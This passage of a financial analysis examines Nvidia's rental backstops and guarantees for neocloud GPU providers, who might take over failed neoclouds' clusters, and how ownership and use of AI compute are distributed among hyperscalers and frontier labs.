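| Market rent per GPU-hour | Who rents from the neocloud | Neocloud receives | Nvidia's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | Its own customers | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | Its own customers | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
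| $2.50 | Nvidia, which rents the chips out again | $3.68 | –$1.18 |
| No demand | Nvidia, which leaves the chips idle | $3.68 | –$3.68 |

The neocloud's revenue falls by at most a third in that year, however far the market falls. The Australian neocloud SharonAI has a backstop for up to 40,000 GPUs. On a cluster of that size, Nvidia would earn about $430 million in the first case, but lose about $410 million in the third and about $1.3 billion in the last.

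The guaranteed price falls each year as the chips age. In the example, it averages $2.36 over six years, while a customer signing a six-year contract would have paid about $4.00. Nishball and colleagues expected most neoclouds to negotiate more than $2.36, but the $4.88 billion total that SharonAI disclosed works out to about $2.33.

Rents were far above these levels in late 2026. The B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, and that rent would have had to fall by about half before a neocloud with a first-year price of $3.68 preferred to rent to Nvidia. A fall that large is plausible, since H100 rents fell by more than half in about two years.

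### Why the lenders gain more than the owner

Banks size their loans as if Nvidia were the only customer, applying their minimum coverage ratio of 1.3 to the income it guarantees. They don't need to forecast rents or judge the neocloud's salespeople, because they are relying mainly on Nvidia, which is rated AA.

If Nvidia is the only customer, Nishball and colleagues estimate that the project would earn a return of zero or slightly less. A return of zero means that a $1 billion cluster brings in $1 billion after running costs over the six years. If the owner borrows $750 million at 8% and repays it evenly over that time, repayments and interest come to about $960 million. The owner has put in $250 million and gets back about $40 million, plus the six-year-old chips.

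Lenders also have less protection than the 1.3 ratio suggests, because cash of $1 billion covers payments of $960 million only 1.04 times. If the ratio starts at 1.3, it must fall below 1.0 in later years, when the guaranteed price is lowest. Lenders can protect themselves by requiring faster repayment or holding back the early surplus, but both leave even less for the parent company. If the backstop were called, it could therefore keep the chip loan out of default while the parent ran out of money to pay its unsecured bondholders.

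A guarantee would also not help much with late construction, which is one of the likelier causes of default. Nvidia is promising to rent capacity, so it probably owes nothing for chips that can't run yet because they lack a building or a power supply.

Firmus, the Australian neocloud that shelved its share sale in October, had one of the biggest backstops. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in June to support Firmus's purchase of an estimated $15 billion of server racks with at least 170,000 GPUs. Investors still turned the company down. *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment chief of a large Australian pension fund liked Firmus's story but not its valuation of about $30 billion. By late October Firmus was trying to raise at least $2 billion privately, and Nvidia was discussing an investment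 of several hundred million dollars. A backstop persuades lenders to provide most of the money for the chips, but the company still has to raise the rest elsewhere.

Nvidia has also sometimes provided part of that. It promised Nscale $1 billion, due around 16 November, but Cape Fear Advisors still listed the payment as unconfirmed on 5 December.

Backstops are also expensive for a neocloud that does well. In the SemiAnalysis model, renting on one-year contracts returns 25.4% a year with a backstop and 40.7% without one. A company that could borrow against a contract with Meta would have no reason to give up that much, so backstops appeal most to companies with weaker customers. By October, Nvidia had begun to offer shorter support for a smaller share of revenue, according to Parekh.

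### What the $170 billion consists of

The most quoted figure for Nvidia's support comes from The Information's October article *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. It combines up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments with more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested, or agreed to invest, in AI cloud companies.

The larger part matches the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed for the period to 26 July.

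| Type of support | Amount | When it costs Nvidia money |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to rent capacity from neoclouds | $36bn | The neocloud can't find customers on better terms |
| Leases that Nvidia has signed and expects to pass on | $20bn | Nobody takes over the lease |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5bn | The neocloud defaults on its lease |
| Guarantees of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | $105bn | OpenAI defaults on its leases |
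| Investments in AI clouds | Over $7bn | Nvidia pays when it invests, and loses money if the company does badly |

More than 60% of the total supports OpenAI, a lab rather than a neocloud. Nvidia signed those guarantees in August, with the developer SB Energy as landlord. Excluding them, $46 billion to $67 billion remains, depending on whether neoclouds take over the leases that Nvidia wants to pass on. The $36 billion of rental promises is about what CoreWeave alone expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, so Nvidia was supporting only part of the industry's expansion.

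Nvidia's guarantees had risen to $118 billion by 25 October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Since OpenAI's share was still $105 billion, the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under the guarantees (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026)).

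The Ohio guarantees can't cost Nvidia much for some time. Each one starts when OpenAI's lease on the part of the site it covers begins, and the first of nine data centres is due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which runs roughly from February 2028 to January 2029. The guarantees cover defined portions of the rent and power bills, shrink over the 20-year leases, and end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

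### CoreWeave's unsold capacity and the $500 billion platform

Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, signed in September 2025, is older than most of these commitments. Until 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's own customers don't use. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, gives the agreement's initial value as $6.3 billion and notes that it could grow. The $36 billion total may not include this agreement, because it belongs to a programme that Nvidia introduced later, in the quarter to July 2026.

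The $6.3 billion agreement is small for a company of CoreWeave's size. Spread over its life, it comes to a little under $1 billion a year, not much more than CoreWeave was paying in interest each quarter. The agreement also addresses a lack of customers, whereas CoreWeave's difficulty in late 2026 was the cost of new financing. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that CoreWeave wouldn't need another backstop. That may be right about demand for its chips, but it doesn't reassure holders of its distressed bonds.

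A much bigger source of money was still mostly a plan. In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several large investment firms, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion over time for AI infrastructure. The firms would provide the money and decide which projects to fund. Nvidia might promise to cover part of the loss on some projects if the equipment were worth less than expected at the end of the financing. Nvidia warned in its filing that the memorandums might not lead to final agreements.

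In early December it was unclear whether the platform had financed anything. On 4 December SpaceX filed the terms of a GPU lease worth up to $51.3 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors found that four of the platform's six named partners were in the group behind the lease. The filings don't show whether this was the platform's first deal. If it was, the first beneficiary was a company with investment-grade ratings that paid 15% of the cost upfront, and a struggling neocloud can offer neither.

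### Would the guarantees fall due in the same slump?

The main objection to Nvidia's guarantees is that they would cost it most when its own chip sales were falling. Neoclouds would call the guarantees if rents collapsed, and rents would probably collapse because customers wanted less computing, which would also reduce demand for new chips. An insurer can cover many houses because they are unlikely to all burn down on the same day, but Nvidia's guarantees mostly depend on the same demand, so many could be called at once.

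OpenAI makes the problem worse. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, generated a meaningful part of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. If OpenAI got into serious trouble, Nvidia could lose chip sales, neoclouds could lose an important tenant, and the Ohio guarantees could also fall due.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who had become interim chief executive by November, told analysts in August that the risk was limited. She argued that Nvidia's systems could be used for other business if a partner changed its plans, according to Fortune (2026). She also said the commitments wouldn't all fall due at once, even if big cloud customers defaulted.

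Nvidia's payment schedule supports the second argument. At the end of July, its rental promises came to no more than $8 billion in any fiscal year before 2032. The peak is in fiscal 2029, when the leases it hopes to pass on add another $1 billion, for a total of $9 billion. Nvidia's operations produced $74.4 billion of cash in the first half of fiscal 2027, an annual rate of about $149 billion, so the peak is about 6% of current cash flow.

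A harsher test adds the other guarantees. The Ohio guarantees come to about $5 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years, and Nvidia might have to pay all $13 billion of the rest in one bad year. That brings the total to $27 billion, or 18% of current cash flow, which is slightly less than the $28.1 billion Nvidia spent on buybacks and dividends in the October quarter. The bill would be far larger if OpenAI's landlord could demand the full $105 billion at once, but only after all nine data centres had opened.

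If a slump cut Nvidia's cash flow by three-quarters, to about $37 billion, the same $27 billion would use up most of it. Nvidia also had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July. Its shares in other companies would be a less reliable reserve, because many of those companies also depend on demand for AI.

In such a slump, Nvidia's purchase commitments would be a bigger problem than its backstops. It had agreed to spend $88 billion on parts and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2029, almost ten times the cost of the backstops and leases. By October its total supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia can cancel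 or postpone some of the orders, but it could still have to pay for parts it couldn't sell.

Lost sales would also matter more to Nvidia than the cost of its backstops and leases. Neoclouds and other customers outside the largest cloud companies bought $47.5 billion of its data-centre equipment in the October quarter. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, losing 6% of those sales would cost it about $9 billion a year in profit, as much as the peak annual cost of the backstops and leases. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to support neoclouds as long as it believes demand will recover.

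Some critics count Nvidia's payment terms as another form of support. Tunguz (2026) calculates that Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days to pay instead of 45, and that they owed it $63 billion. He connects this with financing for the newer buyers of its chips. But Nvidia attributes the increase to large agreements with investment-grade customers, and few neoclouds are investment-grade.

The objection therefore seems right about the timing but too pessimistic about whether Nvidia could pay, at least at the level of promises disclosed in 2026. Those promises were growing quickly, and Nishball and colleagues thought the programme had only just begun. If the rental promises grew ninefold on the same schedule, covering them in the peak year would take half of Nvidia's current cash flow.

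For neoclouds, the greater danger is that Nvidia stops signing new backstops. Contracts bind Nvidia to the existing ones, but a neocloud that needs new chips in 2028 would have to ask for new support, possibly when Nvidia's sales are falling. A neocloud whose backstop had already been called would also have little spare cash to replace its ageing chips.

### What Nvidia would do with the chips

If every neocloud called its backstop, Nvidia would become one of the largest holders of rented AI compute. The $8 billion due in fiscal 2029 would rent roughly 250,000 to 390,000 GPUs for a year at the prices in the SemiAnalysis example. At about two kilowatts each, they would use 0.5 to 0.8 gigawatts. By comparison, CoreWeave had about one gigawatt of active power in June 2026, according to Kindig.

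Nvidia could use some of this computing power itself. It develops Nemotron models and software for driverless cars, and it rented its own chips back from CoreWeave for $1.3 billion in an earlier deal, Project Osprey. But it had already agreed to spend $7 billion on cloud services for its own research in fiscal 2029, so it would have to find uses for about twice as much computing power as it had planned.

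Nvidia would then have to decide who could rent the rest, and at what price. Cheap rentals would help startups and researchers, but they would undercut the neoclouds that Nvidia wants to support and compete with its new chips. Nvidia would probably keep some capacity for its own research, even if outsiders would pay a low rent for it.

Nvidia's control over this capacity would be limited. Neoclouds can take it back as soon as they find a customer who pays more, so Nvidia would find it hard to promise the chips to anyone for long. Neoclouds would also hand over most of the capacity when compute was plentiful, so a lab that Nvidia refused could probably rent elsewhere.

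Nvidia has influence even without a default, and it has more when chips and buildings are scarce, because it chooses which neoclouds get a backstop. It has also signed 15-year leases on buildings that it plans to pass to companies it chooses, and it helps neoclouds find sites with power. In Ohio, it agreed to guarantee OpenAI's rent on condition that the site uses only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

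Nvidia presents the programme as a way to widen access, and its filing lists startups, model builders, businesses, research organisations and governments as the intended users. Lenders prefer five-year contracts with very large companies, but businesses that run AI models for others often refuse to commit for more than a year. Some neoclouds that offered one-year rentals in mid-2026 wanted the entire rent upfront. A backstop lets a neocloud borrow without a long customer contract, so it can rent to customers who won't commit for long.

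Nvidia also benefits commercially, because a larger group of neoclouds would make it less dependent on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which buy its chips while developing their own. Nishball and colleagues present this as one of the programme's aims and are enthusiastic about it. Their firm sells price data and advice to lenders in this market, so it would gain if such lending grew.

Critics call the arrangement circular financing. Kindig notes that Nvidia invested $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius, which then bought many of its chips, and she asks how much of the neoclouds' growth depends on Nvidia's money. The criticism applies more directly to these investments than to the backstops, under which Nvidia pays nothing while other customers rent the chips. But a backstop can still cause overbuilding, because it lets lenders finance chips without checking carefully that anyone will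 want them.

In June 2024, before Nvidia introduced this programme, France's competition authority called Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave worrying. Its opinion on generative AI also described the industry as dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. A company that supplies most of a neocloud's chips, owns some of its shares and guarantees its income could plausibly discourage it from buying a rival's chips.

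Proving that this breaks competition law would be harder. US law generally forbids exclusive deals only when they shut competitors out of a substantial part of a market, and one campus in Ohio might not be enough. Nvidia's rivals use similar methods. AMD has offered to rent back capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips, including Crusoe and Vultr, and Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. These offers give neoclouds some choice of sponsor while money is available, but one already in distress would have much less bargaining power.

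## Who would take over the capacity?

The customer already renting a failed neocloud's chips would usually have the best chance of keeping them, often without buying anything. If that customer no longer wanted them and AI chips were still scarce, a hyperscaler or a frontier lab would probably take over a finished cluster, more likely by renting it than by buying it. Lenders would be left with whatever nobody else wanted. Stronger neoclouds have the skills to rescue a failed one, but in late 2026 even the largest couldn't raise unsecured debt on terms it would accept.

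### Who could still raise money in December 2026

On 4 December SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, filed the terms of a lease on up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment. A company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy the equipment and rent it to SpaceX. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch in advance, or about $7.7 billion in all. It repays the rest over 19 quarters at about 8.28% interest. With every batch installed, it would owe about $3.2 billion a quarter.

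All three major rating agencies class SpaceX as investment grade, and about 48% of its revenue in the September quarter came from outside the division that sells AI and computing power. Feeley thinks this other income persuaded the lenders, because Starlink's subscribers will keep paying whatever happens to GPU rents. Even SpaceX had to accept tougher terms as the deal progressed, with no advance payment in the October version. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reports that lenders also worried that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

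CoreWeave's borrowing terms were more mixed. By 25 November its 9.75% notes had fallen below their October low, to about 74 cents on the dollar, and yielded 17.9%, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*. Yet in early December it priced a $4.3 billion chip-backed loan at three percentage points over SOFR. This was apparently the loan tied to a Meta contract. CoreWeave had expected that loan to yield 7% to 7.5%, less than SpaceX pays. A neocloud could therefore still borrow cheaply to buy chips that Meta had agreed to rent, but probably not to buy a cluster that had no customer.

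Borrowing costs limit what each bidder can offer. Suppose a used cluster will earn $100 million a year, after running costs, for four years and then be worthless. The table shows the most each bidder could pay and still break even.

| Bidder | Cost of money | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, at the rate on its new five-year bonds | 5.85% | $348 million |
| SpaceX, at the rate on its lease | 8.28% | $329 million |
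| CoreWeave, with 70% at DDTL 5.5's rate of 11% and 30% at its bonds' 17.9% | About 13.1% | $297 million |

Meta could pay 17% more than CoreWeave for the same cluster. CoreWeave would have to earn 17% more from the chips to match that bid.

### The customer already using the chips

Meta mainly wants CoreWeave's chips to keep running at the agreed price. If CoreWeave went bankrupt in the United States, Meta might not have to do anything, because CoreWeave and its lenders would want to preserve a profitable contract too.

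Meta could also use the crisis to ask for a lower price. Cape Fear Advisors note that Meta pays only for services it receives and can recover its prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control cause a long enough delay. A serious breach would also trigger the loan's cash trap, so Meta could offer to overlook the breach in return for a discount. Certain customers already had some leverage in 2026. CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepayments out of deferred revenue in the third quarter "as contracts became cancellable", although it has disclosed no refunds.

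The chip lenders would have a say in any discount. Under DDTL 2.1, an amendment that cuts a contract's value by 3% or more triggers a clause that protects them. In the earlier example of a $1 billion cluster, rents could fall by 18% before the cash fell short of the debt payments. Lenders might well accept a cut of that size to keep a customer like Meta. A bigger cut would cost them money, and they would compare it with finding a new tenant.

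In a shortage, though, the customer might have to pay more. In late 2026 CoreWeave was charging more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. A customer with a long contract couldn't easily threaten to leave, because replacing the capacity at short notice could cost twice as much. The neocloud might even want to reject the contract in bankruptcy and rent the chips to someone else. Carmakers faced a similar problem in 2005, when the parts supplier Collins & Aikman filed for Chapter 11. Ford, General Motors and other customers agreed to pay it higher prices and lend it money, because they couldn't replace its parts quickly enough to keep their assembly lines running.

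A loan might suit Meta as well. If it borrowed $1 billion at 5.85% and lent it to a bankrupt neocloud at 11%, it would earn about $51 million a year on the difference. More importantly, Meta could require the neocloud, as a condition of the loan, to keep Meta's contract or to let Meta bring in its own engineers if the service deteriorated. Customers already partly finance CoreWeave through prepayments.

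Meta has the money and the engineers to buy the cluster outright, but it has tried to avoid owning such assets. For example, it uses a separate venture for its huge data centre in Louisiana. Meta has guaranteed part of the site's future value, with a threshold of about $28 billion, but it has concluded that it doesn't control the venture, so it leaves the venture's assets and debts off its balance sheet. If Meta bought CoreWeave's chips, it would take on the risk of owning ageing hardware, which it had been paying CoreWeave to bear. It would probably buy them only if the service was about to stop or the price was very low.

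### Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda

Anthropic is in a weaker position than Meta because its Nscale capacity doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year agreement for about 460 megawatts at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia. The first chips are due there in late 2027.

Nscale's shareholder Aker confirmed a $45 billion contract in a regulatory notice, but the notice didn't name the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. Reuters identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. By October, Nscale and Anthropic were discussing a second deal of about $45 billion, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal*.

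The evidence for the Lambda deal is weaker. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter. The site is in Nueces County, Texas, where the former bitcoin miner Hut 8 is building a data centre. eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, also relies on an unnamed source.

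Anthropic would have good reason to keep its Nscale contract, which works out to about $16 million a year per megawatt, 20% to 35% less than CoreWeave was charging on four- or five-year contracts. A new owner of Monarch would want to raise that price, but it would have to finish the campus first. The full 1.35 gigawatts and an on-site power plant will cost about $71 billion, so Anthropic's share would cost roughly $24 billion if costs are proportional to capacity. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* adds that Nscale hasn't disclosed how much of its contract book depends on construction milestones. If Nscale missed a milestone, Anthropic might be free to leave.

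If Anthropic wanted the site, it would probably look for an investor to buy it rather than pay for it all itself. It could do this through Theseus Infrastructure, which it set up in August with Macquarie (2026), an Australian investment group, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Monarch would be easier to buy than most neocloud sites because Nscale isn't a tenant there. Nscale (2026) agreed in March to buy the company that owned the campus, which has up to 2,250 acres and its own power plans. If Lambda failed instead, Anthropic might be able to lease the Texas building directly from Hut 8 and find another company to supply the chips.

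Anthropic could also seek capacity from other suppliers. It had signed a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack and a $45 billion deal with SpaceX, so losing Nscale would delay its growth but would not shut down the chips it was already using.

### Why another hyperscaler might rent instead of buying

A hyperscaler such as Google could easily afford a failed neocloud's running cluster, and it has engineers who could take it over. Google agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to ServerNews' *Google будет выплачивать SpaceX ежемесячно $920 млн за аренду чипов NVIDIA* (2026). That comes to about $30 billion, or $276,000 per chip. By comparison, the new racks that Firmus planned to buy cost an estimated $88,000 per GPU. Google's rent also covers the building, power and staff, and the chips may not be the same model, but the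 difference is large enough to suggest that Google was paying mainly to avoid waiting for chips that have power.

Google chose to rent, however, and SpaceX will be left with the ageing chips when the contract ends. A hyperscaler could make a similar deal with a failed neocloud's lenders. It would get the computing power for two or three years, and the lenders would bear the risk of low resale values.

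Hyperscalers have also turned down capacity that wasn't ready. TechFeed, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Nscale offered Monarch to Microsoft and Google before Anthropic took it. Microsoft withdrew after reviewing its data centres, and Google declined after studying its spending plans. A hyperscaler with its own building plans probably sees little benefit in taking over someone else's construction site. Money was probably a smaller obstacle. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon sold convertible notes in early December at just 0.75% interest, though buyers accepted that rate partly because they could exchange the notes for shares.

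Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips and plan new data halls around them. Used Nvidia racks would compete with those chips for power and engineers' time. Other hyperscalers could wait to buy. A customer that lets its contract lapse can move to newer chips and leave the neocloud with the rest of the lease. If demand for AI fell, hyperscalers would lose very little by waiting, and few would bid.

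A hyperscaler that has already guaranteed the rent is more likely to take over the capacity. Google has backed leases on data centres in Kentucky for Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such support can also secure rights to the capacity. If the tenant stopped paying, Google would owe money for the building anyway, so using it would cost little extra. Nvidia would be in a similar position with the capacity it has promised to rent.

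### CoreWeave's failed bid for Core Scientific

A stronger neocloud would want a failed rival's power, customers and engineers. Its staff could run the cluster with little training, but paying for the acquisition would be harder. In July 2025, when investors were much keener on neoclouds, CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for about $9 billion in shares. CoreWeave wanted Core Scientific's 1.2 gigawatts of power capacity, as Sacra notes, and expected to avoid more than $10 billion in future rent.

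CoreWeave offered Core Scientific's shareholders 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of theirs, worth $20.40 when the companies announced the deal. The ratio was fixed, so every $10 fall in CoreWeave's share price reduced the offer by about $1.24. CoreWeave's shares fell, and the offer was soon worth less than Core Scientific's market price. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder, campaigned against the deal, and shareholders rejected it on 30 October 2025. Core Scientific's board had already turned down an offer of about $1 billion from CoreWeave in June 2024.

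The refusal of CoreWeave's shares by Core Scientific's shareholders is a poor guide to a bankruptcy sale, because a court can approve such a sale without a shareholder vote. The method of payment matters more. Core Scientific was a healthy company, so its owners could turn the shares down. A failed neocloud's creditors would usually want cash and would be even less likely to accept shares in a similar company. If the whole sector were in trouble, its shares would be worth least at the time when failed companies' assets were selling at low prices.

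The neocloud deals of 2026 were mostly about getting power or software. Besides the Monarch campus, Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale, whose software spreads AI work across many machines, for about $1.65 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*). Among smaller companies, the founders of Canopy Wave, a GPU cloud company, will run the business formed by its merger with SAIHEAT (Mergers & Acquisitions, 2026, *SAIHEAT and Canopy Wave Merge*). Neither deal rescued a large neocloud, and Nscale itself needed at least $30 billion more by December.

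GlobalData expects weaker neoclouds to merge or find a buyer, and Gibson reports its view that this will happen faster if the Nscale and Lambda share sales fail. If those share sales failed, more neoclouds would probably be up for sale, but Nscale and Lambda would have less money to buy them. A neocloud would be a more credible bidder if a customer like Meta promised to rent the chips, because the neocloud could then borrow against that promise.

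### Could a credit fund run Colossus?

Lenders mostly want their money back, but some have prepared in case they have to run a cluster. xAI's lenders, for example, secured the right to take over Colossus and rent it out. SpaceX has since bought xAI and may have refinanced the $5 billion debt, so the right is perhaps most useful as a model for other loans.

McNulty doubts that a fund such as Apollo or Diameter Capital Partners would want to use the capacity, since the operations team might leave. SpaceX's experience gives her some support. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site with its other data centres. A credit fund would be unlikely to do better without the operations team.

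But Anthropic then agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, according to the share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026). Four months of that rent would equal the whole $5 billion, before running costs. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, though, so the lenders could rely on only about $3.75 billion.

A fund therefore needs a tenant and an operator more than it needs its own engineers. Generate Capital took over Compute North's bitcoin-mining sites and paid another mining company to run them. For a GPU cluster, the obvious choices of operator are another neocloud or the failed company's own staff. Few companies could take over a cluster at short notice, so the operator could charge a high fee.

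Some lenders would be under pressure to sell. Life insurers are big lenders to data centres, and they must hold more capital against riskier bonds. Feeley puts the requirement at about $10 million per $1 billion of bonds rated A-minus, and $95 million per $1 billion of bonds rated single-B. An insurer whose safe loan became risky might therefore prefer to sell quickly at a modest loss. A private credit fund could wait longer, and could bid for the chips with the debt it was owed instead of cash.

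Even a company that owns the chips on paper may struggle to repossess them. Under SpaceX's new lease, the Apollo-managed company owns the GPUs, but SpaceX can buy them for a nominal sum after making all the lease payments. If SpaceX went bankrupt, a US court would probably treat the lease as a loan, and the lessor would need the court's permission to take the chips.

### Buyers with government money

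Sovereign wealth funds and other state-backed investors have the money for large sites and can wait many years for a return. Some also want to secure computing power for their own country or gain a stake in the AI industry. They are best suited to owning buildings for a lab that brings its own expertise, as GIC's part in Theseus shows. In October 2025, a group that included MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion.

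Feeley expects sovereign investors to buy powered sites at a fraction of what they cost to build. The buyer in his Global Crossing example, Singapore Technologies Telemedia, was linked to the state. But Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company that had planned to share the purchase, withdrew in 2003 after US officials raised security concerns. Global Crossing spent almost two years in bankruptcy before the sale closed. Its fibre-optic cables could survive the delay, but AI chips would lose much of their value in that time.

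A foreign state-backed fund is therefore a more plausible buyer for land, buildings and power than for chips. A government might act faster to save a site in its own country. Feeley thinks some public body will eventually decide that a powered campus is too important to shut down, but he gives no example of a public body that has done so.

### When each buyer is the likeliest

Several of these buyers could share one failed neocloud. For example, a credit fund could own the chips and pay a neocloud to run them for Meta, in a building that belongs to a sovereign fund.

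| Buyer | Likeliest when | What it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| The existing customer | The cluster works, and replacing it would cost more or take too long | The computing power, under its old contract or a revised one; the chips only if service is about to stop |
| Another hyperscaler or lab | Chips are scarce, the site has power and the existing customer has left | A rental contract for the whole cluster; ownership if the price is very low |
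| A stronger neocloud | Only a few neoclouds are in trouble, and a strong customer promises to rent the chips | The chips, contracts and staff together |
| The lenders | Nobody offers more than the lenders could earn by renting out the chips | The chips, until prices recover or the lenders find a buyer |
| A state-backed investor | The site will be useful for decades, a tenant is ready and the sale can wait for a security review | The land, building and power |

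Who took over the capacity would depend more on why the neoclouds failed than on the differences between bidders. If they failed because they had borrowed too much during a chip shortage, the bidders in the first two rows would probably take over most of the running clusters. If they failed because demand for AI had dropped, customers would let their contracts lapse and hyperscalers would not bid. Lenders would then own far more chips than they had planned to and have to compete with one another for tenants.

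## Would control of AI compute become more concentrated?

Ownership of AI chips would probably become more concentrated if several neoclouds failed, because the buyers with the most money already own most of the chips. Control over their use would change much less, since hyperscalers and frontier labs already rent a large part of the neoclouds' capacity. Competition authorities could stop a hyperscaler from buying a large neocloud, but would be less able to stop it from renting the same chips.

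### Owning, renting and supplying the chips

A chip's owner can sell it, borrow against it and choose the next customer when a contract ends. During a contract, the customer decides what the chip computes. Chip suppliers, such as Nvidia, and lenders influence who gets chips in the first place and on what terms.

For example, if CoreWeave's subsidiary at Ellendale defaulted and its lenders took the chips, Meta would probably keep using them until its contract ended. The new owner could then raise the price or rent the chips to one of Meta's rivals.

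A company can also gain the use of computing power without buying it. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from its competitor SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the site's computing power at about 300,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Some computing capacity passes through several companies. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* describes Microsoft renting chips from CoreWeave and Lambda when it couldn't install its own fast enough for OpenAI. The two neoclouds owned the chips, Microsoft held the contracts and OpenAI used the chips. A new owner could have replaced either neocloud without affecting Microsoft or OpenAI.

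### Who owned and used AI compute at the end of 2025

The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. It counts compute in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

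No public register of chips exists, so these figures are partly inferred. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with total sales, takes the share that Nvidia attributes to its largest customers, and divides it among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. An Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share of the total at about two-thirds, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. It credits some jointly owned chips to the technology company involved, and it counts chips when the supplier books the sale, which can be months before they start operating.

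Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates the compute that five frontier labs used, regardless of who owned it. The table gives its estimates from September 2026.

| Lab | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
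| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by then, and Epoch thinks roughly 16 million of those were running, so the labs used about 38% of the running chips. If new chips take six months to start running instead of three, the number running falls to 12 million and the labs' share rises to 51%.

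OpenAI's figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives a similar answer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

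The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than their ownership or use. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents, or about 65%. Neocloud failures might reduce that share over time, because Google and Amazon, which also design their own chips, would buy some of the chips that neoclouds no longer could.

### What the neoclouds own, and who already rents it

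Epoch doesn't publish a separate figure for neoclouds because it groups them under "Other" with government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Subtracting the five hyperscalers, Chinese companies and SpaceX from the world total leaves about 21%, which is the most that neoclouds could have owned.

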